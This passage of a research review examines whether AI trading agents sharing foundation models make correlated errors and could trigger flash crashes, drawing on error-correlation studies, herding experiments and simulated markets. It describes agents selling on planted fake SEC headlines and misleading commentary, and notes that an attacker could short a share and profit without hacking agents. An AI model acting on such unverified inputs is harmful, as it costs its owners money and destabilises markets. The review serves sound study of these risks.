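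If buyers absorb half of the outstanding sales each minute, spreading an order over ten minutes cuts the largest price fall to a fifth of what selling it all at once would cause. If they absorb 5% each minute, the largest fall is still 80% of that amount. Selling slowly helps a lot only if it is slow compared with the arrival of new buyers. The 2010 crash fits this, since the mutual fund group had earlier sold as many contracts far more slowly without causing a crash, but the market was already nervous on 6 May.

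Timing also affects which other rules the sales trigger. Many investors sell when volatility rises, and the usual measures of volatility square each price change. One fall of 10% adds 100 to such a measure, while ten falls of 1% add 10. A rule based on the total loss, such as a stop-loss order, responds the same way in both cases, provided the price does not recover between the smaller falls.

Kohli's proof of this assumes that price impact is proportional and permanent. When Kohli relaxed those assumptions in the full simulation, the pattern reversed, and spreading out sales helped more with the rules triggered by losses than with those triggered by volatility. Prices had time to recover between sales, and most of the volatility came from outside events, which slower selling could not change.

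The same arithmetic applies to a thousand agents that share a model and all decide to sell. If they sell within a second, the market in effect receives one very large order, but the orders arrive gradually if each agent waits until its owner next opens an app.

### Different models, one selling rule

Kohli distinguishes correlated views from synchronised actions for this reason. Correlated views make the agents' combined error larger, and synchronised selling rules raise *b*. Suppose an error of typical size would move the price by 1% if all 1,000 agents made it. The typical price move that results from the agents' errors is then:

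| | No feedback | *b* = 0.6 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| Correlated errors (*r* = 0.48) | 0.7% | 1.7% | 7% |

The agents with unrelated errors look safe in this table even when *b* is 0.9 only because their own mistakes produce a small shock. If bad outside news lowers the price by 1%, they will turn it into a 10% fall, just as the correlated agents would. Having many different models does not protect a market whose traders all sell when the price falls. The option hedging in the 2016 sterling crash was this kind of selling.

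Variety in the rules themselves does lower *b*. In the example with $50 billion of insured funds, a 1% fall triggered $600 million of sales. If other investors have a rule to buy $300 million of shares after the same fall, net sales are $300 million, *b* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the multiplier drops from 2.5 to about 1.4. Those investors could be running the same foundation model as the sellers, with different instructions.

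### Running because others may run

Agents can also sell before the price has fallen, because they expect others to. Danielsson and Uthemann analyse this as a game in which financial institutions either run, by selling and withdrawing funds, or stay. One bank's payoffs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Gain 2 | Lose 8 |
| Run | 0 | Lose 3 |

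Running costs the bank 2 if there is no crisis and saves it 5 if there is one. The bank should therefore run even if it thinks a crisis is unlikely, as long as it puts the chance above two in seven, or about 29%.

The chance of a crisis depends on the other banks, so each bank does best by doing what the others do. Economists often predict whether banks will stay or run with a "global game", a model in which each bank gets a slightly different signal of how many departures the system can survive. A bank that is exactly undecided cannot tell whether the others' signals are better or worse than its own, so it treats every possible number of departures as equally likely. With these payoffs, a bank runs if it thinks the system could not survive losing five-sevenths of the banks, or about 71%. A system that could have survived losing 60% of them therefore collapses, because nearly all of them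 decide to run.

Danielsson and Uthemann find that AI makes crises faster and more severe because it processes information better, relies on common data and acts quickly. In a game like this one, more precise signals lead the banks to run at almost the same time. Speed matters because late sellers get worse prices. Danielsson gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm whose banks rushed to sell its shares when it collapsed. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. If faster rivals raise the table's loss from staying from 8 to 23, the bank should run once the chance of a crisis reaches 9%.

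The key assumption is that withdrawing becomes more attractive as more institutions withdraw. The institutions don't need to share a model or even communicate, because when one withdraws, prices move, and the others can take the move as information and withdraw too.

Common data may not make a crisis more likely. If every bank receives the same signal, each can predict the others better, but this could help them all stay as easily as run. Danielsson accepts that AI systems could settle on either outcome, but expects a monoculture to favour the crisis because the same few models would process the same signals in the same way. That would make the systems act together, but it doesn't explain why they would run rather than stay.

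Nagaraj and Lee study a different kind of dependence, in which agents copy some of one another's behaviour. If each agent adds a fraction *d* of its peers' average harm to its own, the same feedback multiplier applies, and the fleet's average harm is 1/(1 − *d*) times what it would be without copying. A *d* of 0.5 doubles it. In a large fleet with no common shock, copying raises the average harm but doesn't make it less predictable.

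Average harm can rise across the whole fleet if agents rely on one another more under stress, even if every agent runs a different model and they have no other exposure in common. Suppose *d* is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 in bad conditions, which occur 3% of the time. With the agents' own harm again at 0.15, average harm rises from 0.17 to 0.38 in those conditions. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in *d* a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it yet. If agents don't rely on one another more under stress, this source of shared risk disappears.

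## Do agents built on foundation models make the same mistakes?

The third premise of the argument from flash crashes is that AI agents that share a foundation model will act alike. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving models the same questions separately and comparing the answers. How much similarity amplifies a shock depends on *r*, the correlation between agents' errors, and the value of 0.48 used for language models comes from one experiment.

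Agents can resemble each other for four reasons, and each needs a different test:

| Source of likeness | What the agents have in common | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Everything the model learned | Compare copies of one model with pairs of different models |
| Same provider | One company's data and methods | Compare pairs from one company with pairs from different companies |
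| Same training data | Much of the text they learned from | Hard to test, because few developers disclose their data |
| Same live inputs | The news and prices they read when they decide | Give the agents different information and see whether they still agree |

These sources often occur together. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 published designs for trading agents. Of these, 12 used models from the GPT-4 family and 14 read news. If two such agents make the same bad trade, we can't tell from the trade alone whether the model or the headline caused it.

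Models can also agree often without sharing errors. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, because both are right at least that often. The more useful studies therefore look at the questions models get wrong.

### Copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of ten AI forecasters, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The copies bet on which of two answers was correct for questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Across 50 questions, the average correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Groups of 5 to 40 copies were all equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.5 independent forecasters.

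The 0.70 correlation covers only pairs of honest agents, but it comes from markets in which at least one of the ten agents had instructions to bet against the truth. The agents could also see the current price, which told them something about each other's bets. Llama copies that answered separately had a lower correlation of 0.59, but ten of them are still equivalent to only 1.6 independent agents. Copies of a Mistral model reached 0.83, and the average for four model families was 0.68. Most of the correlation therefore came from the models and the questions rather than the market.

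For pairs of different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. The difference between 0.68 and 0.40 is a rough estimate of how much sharing a model adds to the correlation. Some of the remaining 0.40 reflects the difficulty of the questions. For example, forecasters with nothing in common would have errors correlated at about 0.19 if half of the questions were hard and every forecaster had a 90% chance of getting each easy question right and a 50% chance of getting each hard one right. TruthfulQA's questions are meant to mislead people, so people's errors would probably be correlated too, but Begin and colleagues did not test any people.

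They trace much of the likeness between copies to preference tuning, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour answers that people or automated graders prefer. The Tulu 3 models allow a fairly clean test, because their developer released versions from before and after this stage. Preference tuning raised the correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times as large. This shows that tuning makes a model more consistent with itself, but not whether it makes rival companies' models more alike.

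### Different models, same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of different models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and HuggingFace (349 models). Whenever two models got the same question wrong, the researchers checked whether both had chosen the same wrong answer.

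| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average over all pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random. The percentages show that different models' errors are far from random, but not that models are more alike than people would be. There is some evidence on that comparison from creative tasks. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett found language models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

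Models can also fail on the same question without making the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. Where the wrong answers differ, the errors would partly cancel in a market.

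On HuggingFace, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same underlying architecture did so about 8 points more often. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points. In the researchers' regression, two Helm models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

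Models from different companies can also provide almost no diversity. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs. The researchers measured how far each model's ratings differed from a human's. For two average models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because if the human rated an applicant too harshly, every sensible model would differ from that rating in the same direction.

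They then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the low rankings were correct. But a suitable applicant whom one model ranked too low could not count on another firm's model to rank them higher.

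### Do better models resemble each other more?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the study's measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model assigned to each answer. In a preliminary analysis, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened the trend.

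Part of this pattern has a less worrying explanation. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes, and the questions they are still marked wrong on are the hardest ones and those with a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong, two excellent models will give the same correct answer and the test will count it as a shared error.

Ross and colleagues looked for the same pattern in trading decisions, where agreement among models can move a price. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model responded to every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. For each model, they then fitted a line that predicts its trade from the price gap, and kept the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted trades. In a hypothetical example,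 if the line predicted that a model would buy 10 shares and it bought 14, the residual would be 4.

Ross and colleagues calculated the correlation between the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of the seven models, then tested whether the models' average capability or a shared provider predicted it. Average capability predicted the correlation when measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001), and by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer (p = 0.001), but a shared provider did not (p = 0.28 and 0.39). However many models were averaged, the variance of the residuals could not fall below 0.010, about half of the 0.021 for a single model. The ratio of these variances, about 0.48, is the correlation that Kohli later used.

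The result about providers is much weaker than it sounds. The paper lists eight models for its panel experiments, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the text describes seven. Any seven of these would include only three pairs from the same company. A comparison with so few pairs could easily miss an effect of the size that Kim and colleagues found among hundreds of models, so it would be unwise to conclude from this experiment either that buying from different companies makes no difference or that it makes a large one.

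The result about capability is stronger but also has problems. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect several data points, and the reported p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Most of the listed models are small or old, including a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and two of OpenAI's "nano" models. The two measures of capability also rank some of them differently. One nano model came second to last of the eight on MMLU-Pro but third on Chatbot Arena.

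The residuals also aren't necessarily mistakes, because they include sensible responses to the analysts' views. A weak model may ignore those views or respond to them erratically, which alone would lower its correlation with the others. Better models might then correlate more because they are less noisy and use the whole scenario, even if they have no more biases in common. A regression that also removed the responses to trend, volatility and analysts' views would help to separate this effect from shared biases.

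### Stock predictions from rival models

In *AI and Financial Fragility*, McClellan (2025) asked eight models from companies in the United States, Canada, France and China to predict the prices of nine stocks and two index funds over periods from a day to a year. The median correlation between predictions was positive for every pair of models, including pairs from different countries. DeepSeek and GPT had a median correlation of 1.0, the highest possible, while Claude and Mistral, the least similar pair, had an average of 0.27.

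McClellan did not check whether the predictions were right, so the study measures agreement rather than shared error. Every model received the same recent price, the same four economic indicators and little else, which would push even unrelated models towards similar answers. Each model had only 55 tasks, so the results for particular stocks or periods are based on very few predictions. For example, Mistral's predictions over three months moved in the opposite direction to all the others', which may be due to chance.

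*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) has better data for this purpose, because its predictions were live and could turn out wrong. From February to November 2026, Zhang's system asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately each day about 24 large US stocks, mostly in technology. When all three gave a Buy or Sell call on the same stock, all three calls were Buys more than 95% of the time. Over the following 20 or so trading days, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

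The correlation is so high partly because of how Zhang counted. Three models that all recommend the same stock will all be right or all be wrong, whatever their reasons. The calculation also leaves out every case in which at least one model recommended holding. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls and Claude in only 1.8%, so most of DeepSeek's Sells must have come when another model recommended holding. In a market, one agent selling while another holds is a real difference in behavior. Zhang's own calls were also optimistic, with 830 of 833 being Buys.

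The models also erred toward buying, whereas a flash crash needs sellers. Even when the Nasdaq-100 had fallen over the previous 20 days or so, 95.6% of the three-way calls were unanimous Buys. Agents that acted on those calls might have inflated a bubble, but they would have been buying in a falling market. Agreement was no higher after a fall than in calm markets, where it was 97.0%. This is only weak reassurance about a panic, because the sample contains one major sell-off and the models gave daily advice. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) raises the possibility that models that disagree in normal times could converge under stress if their internal representations of the market are similar.

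Live inputs can mislead different models at the same time, though not equally. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested whether models would follow fake analyst ratings. The paper's herding score for these ratings averaged about 30%, but ranged from 10% to 60% depending on the model. Larger models were not clearly more resistant. A false rating that reached every agent would therefore sway only some of them.

### Models that herd less than people

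The evidence people most naturally cite against the third premise is a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). It repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an asset that starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Herding here means ignoring one's own signal to trade with the majority.

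The researchers gave the same task to two versions of Claude, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In one version of the game, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed. In the other, there is only a 15% chance that it has. An updated presentation, Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gives these results:

| Share of decisions | People | Models, average |
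|---|---|---|
| **Value has certainly changed** | | |
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Followed the majority regardless of signal | 5% | 0% |
| **Value may have changed** | | |
| Followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Followed the majority regardless of signal | 6% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders could lead to fewer bubbles caused by following the crowd. That is a reasonable inference about contagion, since an agent that ignores other traders won't pass on their panic. Their conclusion has much less bearing on correlated failure, and they state that monoculture is not their focus. When the change in value was uncertain, three of the four models followed their own signal in every decision, so any two of them would have made the same trade given the same signal. These models' trades differed only because the experiment gave traders different signals, whereas a thousand agents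 reading one headline would all receive the same one.

The four models also shared a mistake, which was that they never followed the majority of earlier traders, even though doing so was the most profitable choice in 22% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price had reached 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only the accuracy of its own signal, so it valued the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. A trader who also learned from the earlier trades would have valued it at 96 or 83, and should have bought either way. This mistake probably steadies prices, but models from three companies all made it.

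When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the models followed the majority more often. They did so in 47% of decisions, still short of the 82% in which it would have been the most profitable choice. Banks want their agents to make money and might well give them similar guidance, so agents may herd more in practice than the models did without it.

The models differed a good deal in other respects. When the value had certainly changed, Llama followed its own signal 98% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, so two models from one provider behaved quite differently. Results from simulated markets are also mixed. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports a wide range of behaviour across models, while *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that model traders' final wealth clustered more tightly than people's.

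Hansen and Lee found that 99% of the models' decisions followed the signal when green stood for good news and red for bad. When the colours were reversed, only 51% did, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good. This mistake probably comes from training data. Most models have presumably learned from human writing that red means danger, so using a different provider would offer little protection.

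### Can instructions and tools make copies diverge?

Giving copies of one model different roles can make their errors less correlated. When Begin and colleagues assigned their ten forecasters roles such as skeptic or domain expert, the correlation between errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. That is nearly as low as the 0.40 they got by mixing two model families, but ten forecasters with errors that correlated are still worth only about two independent ones.

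Making the models' answers more random also reduced the correlation. Raising the setting that controls randomness from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly affected accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, largely because the copies were guessing, and accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%.

Roles affected trading decisions too. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, models followed their own signal in 54% of decisions when told to act as a robo-adviser and 90% when told to act as a human, with the other roles in between. None of the roles produced herding. However, Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that changing a model's prompt or randomness did not stop it from writing similar code.

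The researchers in these experiments deliberately chose different roles. Real customers may ask for much the same thing, such as good returns without large losses, and their instructions would then add little variety.

There is less evidence about memory and tools. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a record of its earlier decisions and reasoning, but they did not test whether different memories made copies diverge. Different memories probably would if they held information that other agents lacked. Tools may add less variety than expected because, as McClellan argues, most firms' agents will search the same public sources.

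*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) partly tests whether different models make the same mistakes. The models could search about 2.1 million news articles before making a forecast. The existing models still predicted gains in 69% to 76% of tasks, although only 51% of the returns were positive. Further training on forecasting reduced this optimism in a 30-billion-parameter model, so a bias that many models share need not be permanent.

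## What happens when many language-model agents trade in a simulated market?

Most tests of whether models think alike compare their answers to the same question. In a market, each answer becomes an order that moves the price, and other agents see the new price before they decide. Large-scale data on the combined trading of AI-managed money do not yet exist, as Kohli notes, so researchers have built artificial markets. The three main experiments all date from autumn 2026. Two of them, by Ross and colleagues and by Wang and Saxena, used real language models' decisions, while the third, by Kohli, used agents that follow fixed rules.

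### Accurate information steadies the price

Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. The asset's true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 a third of the way through and drops to $90 after two-thirds. The language-model traders receive the current and recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. After each round, the price moves in proportion to purchases minus sales, divided by the number of traders. The researchers replaced more and more of the noise traders with copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) and ran each mix of traders five times with different random numbers.

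The average gap between the price and the true value shrank steadily as the models' share grew. When every trader was a copy of Gemini, the gap was about $1.33, compared with $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. The gap was smaller for models that placed larger orders in response to mispricing. Gemini bought about 1.5 units for each dollar of underpricing, while Sonnet bought about 1.15. Sonnet scores highest of the three on standard tests, but it left the largest pricing errors because it placed smaller orders. Three models are too few to support a general claim about capability. The noise traders are also easy to beat, since they ignore the asset's value.

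In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, model traders also usually kept prices near the true value, in a type of market where people tend to produce bubbles. Most of the models forecast prices more accurately than people did.

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, got a more mixed result with eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o trading a share through an order book. The share paid an average dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5%, so the share was worth 1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28. The price rose towards $28 when trading opened at $14, but it was still far above that after 15 rounds when trading opened at $56. The overpricing may have more to do with the experiment's setup than with GPT-4o, because two of the eight traders were told to be optimistic, none were told to be pessimistic, and nobody could sell short.

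The agents also stuck to the strategies in their instructions even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might respond to the same conditions in the same way, but does not measure this.

### The same false story for everyone

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in every round. In the control runs, these were ordinary remarks that pointed in different directions, and the models still priced the asset better than the noise traders. In the other runs, the researchers used all eight to claim that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and to tell the agents to trade on a lower figure. In these runs, the price moved further from the true value as the models' share grew. With no noise traders left, the average error was five to seven times what it was with noise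 traders alone.

With the mixed commentary, every order pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

This experiment tests obedience as much as judgement. If the agents accept the instruction, an asset worth $120 will end up trading at around $90, whichever model they use. Human traders might well do the same if their employer gave them that instruction. The misleading commentary never stopped, nobody contradicted it, and the researchers ran each condition only three times. Still, the result shows that using many copies of a model offers no protection against a bad input they all rely on. It is less informative about flash crashes, because the false price lasts as long as the commentary does, and a market maker always offers to trade with a fixed gap of 0.5% between its buying and selling prices.

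Wang and Saxena gave three models a headline without telling them how to respond to it. The models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each held 300 shares of a large US company and could buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the price change over the previous five minutes, whether the position was losing money, and whether the model saw an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. They put each of the resulting 108 situations to each model three times. They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets.

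| Share of decisions to sell | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| No headline, falling price, position losing money | 0% | 89% after a 6% fall | Up to 33% |
| Fake press release about the company Emulex (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake Associated Press tweet (2013), one name changed | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of a Pentagon explosion (2023) | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
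| Fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the SEC headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline was about a lower profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation, and when the prompt imitated a trading team with analysts and a cautious risk manager.

The three models differed much more on the hoaxes. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, usually on the grounds that the news needed confirmation, but it sold every time on the Emulex press release. The models' shared weakness therefore depends on the kind of falsehood, and an attacker could test several before choosing one.

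Gemini seems to have recognised the Associated Press tweet from its training. It sold in only 28% of decisions when the text included President Obama's name, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96%. Replaying a famous event can therefore understate how often a model would act on a new false report.

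### Why slow agents still crash the market

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that make decisions the way these models did. The agents trade a single stock, worth $100 a share throughout, for an hour in one-second steps. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Each order moves the price, and this effect can grow up to fivefold as trading becomes more volatile. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, took to reach a decision. The agents' schedules are staggered so that they do not all decide in the same second.

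The fake SEC headline reaches about 93% of the agents ten minutes into the hour, because 14 of the 15 agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed read news. They define a flash crash as a fall in price to at least 5% below the true value. With 100 DeepSeek agents, one headline caused a crash in 2% of runs. The rate rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed with all three models.

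Four minutes is short compared with the time the value traders need to buy what the agents are selling, though it is very long by the standards of high-frequency trading. The market's settings allow a rough check of this. In a separate test with no agents, a program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below the true value, so their buying should match the program's selling when the price is 200 ÷ 80 = $2.50 below it. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%.

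With 400 DeepSeek agents, about 373 see the headline and sell 112,000 shares in total. That is slightly less than the program sold, but the orders arrive within about four minutes, at 467 shares a second. The same calculation gives a fall of $5.83, which already counts as a crash. The average low was deeper, at about 9.6%, because each agent sells 300 shares at once. Several orders sometimes arrive close together, and each moves the price further once the market is volatile.

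The calculation also explains why 200 agents are a borderline case. Selling at their average rate would lower the price by only about $2.90, so the price falls by more than 5% only if their orders are bunched together. With 400 agents, steady selling at the average rate is enough to pass 5%.

In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 until the first orders arrived, about four minutes after the headline. It then fell to around $91 and recovered within minutes. With that many agents, their owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings, because the agents sold most of the shares well below their true value. Someone who sold the share short before posting the headline could have profited without hacking any of the agents.

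The agents in these runs drew their decisions from a table of the models' earlier answers. As a check, Wang and Saxena gave Luna the simulated prices and had it make every decision live for the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 with 400, the same as with the table. This result is useful because the live model could have stopped selling once the price had collapsed.

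Selling on bad news is sensible when the news is true, so the researchers also tested a case in which the share actually lost 8% of its value. With 400 agents, the price fell 9.6% to 11.1% below that lower value. Part of the harm therefore comes from the size and timing of the orders, even when the agents are right about the direction.

### Agents that sell because the price fell

The agents can cause a crash after a fake headline even if they ignore one another. Wang and Saxena also tested feedback selling by starting a price fall from outside and measuring how much the agents added to it.

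The first outside shock was the ten-minute sale of 120,000 shares, which lowered the price by 2.6% without any agents. It turned into a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. The second shock was a larger sale, modelled on the 2010 flash crash, which lowered the price by 9.2% without agents. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened that fall to 13.8%. Doubling their number took it to 17.3%, and a market with 800 of them lost 23.7%. The crash pushed the agents' positions into loss, and DeepSeek tends to sell a losing position when the price is dropping.

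Luna's agents did not deepen either crash, because Luna did not trade on price changes alone. Gemini's agents bought part of the dip but also sold some losing positions, and 800 of them deepened the larger crash only to 11.6%. So a model can be able to start a crash without being able to amplify one.

These figures depend on small samples of the models' behaviour, since the researchers had only nine answers for each market condition. They redrew those answers at random 30 times to see how much the results might shift. The 17.3% figure was fairly stable, mostly between 15.8% and 18.1%. For 800 Gemini agents, however, the share of runs in which the smaller sale became a crash ranged from 0% to 100%, so that result is unreliable.

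When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9%. The faster agents sold earlier in the decline, and the value traders had less time to buy between waves of sales.

### Mixing the models, clocks and orders

Wang and Saxena reran the experiment with many changes to the agents and the market. These figures are for DeepSeek agents, except where the models are mixed, and most come from 30 or 50 runs.

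| Change | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Depth of the 2010-sized crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Decision cycles of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Five types of investor in the prompts | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% (4.6% without agents) |

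Mixing the models barely helped against the headline, because all three models sell in response to it. It did help against the outside crash, because a third of the agents in the mix ran on Luna.

Varying the decision cycles affected the headline crash most. Some agents sold within a couple of minutes and others much later, so the value traders had time to buy in between. Real agents probably run on different schedules, which makes this setting more realistic than the standard one. Varying the cycles raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four orders had a similar effect. It prevented the bunching of sales that 200 agents need to cause a crash, but could not slow the total flow of sales from 400.

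Giving the agents different kinds of owners had mixed effects. Agents acting for a buy-and-hold saver or a value investor kept their shares after the headline, which usually protected the market when there were only 200 agents. But agents told to follow trends sold as prices fell, so a more varied population can include new sources of selling. With the five types of investor, 400 Luna agents deepened the 2010-sized crash from 9.2% to 12.7%, although Luna had been harmless in that crash under the standard prompt.

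The market in these tests is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share. When the market was made two, five and ten times deeper, the number of agents needed to crash it rose roughly in proportion. At five times the depth, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison assumes that all 1,500 agents trade the same share based on the same model's decisions, which may be rare. An agent that spreads its client's money over 50 companies would also have far fewer shares of any one company to sell.

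### A market of automated portfolios

Kohli's simulation covers that broader case, in which agents manage whole portfolios for many clients. Kohli, the sole author, calibrated it by taking some settings from published estimates and choosing others.

The market contains 20 large US companies, and its underlying price moves come from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. Many agents have automatic selling rules as well as opinions about the shares. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. Kohli measures how far the agents' own trades push the market down over five days, and reports a tail loss, which is the size of fall exceeded only 1% of the time.

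The tail loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. On average, doubling the agents' share raised the loss by a little under 40%. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the growing risk.

The speed of the service also affected tail losses. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that uses the same opinions but reviews each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' tail losses were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the adviser's.

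Kohli also replayed real market falls with agents managing 10% of the market:

| Episode | Fall in the 20 shares without agents | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper |
| 2020, start of the Covid pandemic | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |
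| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | Almost none |

The agents did the most damage in 2020, when a fast fall in prices and a jump in volatility led many of them to cut their holdings at nearly the same time. In 2008 they sold early in a long decline and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point. The 2020 figure would make a poor forecast because prices that spring already reflected whatever automatic selling happened at the time, and Kohli's agents sell again on top of it. The replay also leaves out investors who might have bought the cheaper shares.

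Concentration among model providers did not raise tail losses, which were, if anything, slightly lower with a single provider than with fully independent views. Kohli also simulated 240 markets with randomly chosen settings and tried to predict the tail losses in each. The agents' share of the market explained about 23% of the variation, and provider concentration explained none.

This seems to contradict Wang and Saxena, who found that mixing models made an outside crash shallower. The results differ because Wang and Saxena let the language model itself decide whether to sell a losing position, so switching an agent from DeepSeek to Luna also changes its selling rule. Kohli instead puts the selling rules in separate software and gives every provider's clients the same mix of them, so switching models changes little except which shares an agent prefers.

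Provider concentration mattered in Kohli's market when only one provider received bad information. A false pessimistic signal lowered the market by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When every provider received the signal, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, whether the agents mostly used one provider or were spread evenly over ten. Similarly, three different models all sold in Wang and Saxena's headline test.

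### Speculators that learn to create a bubble

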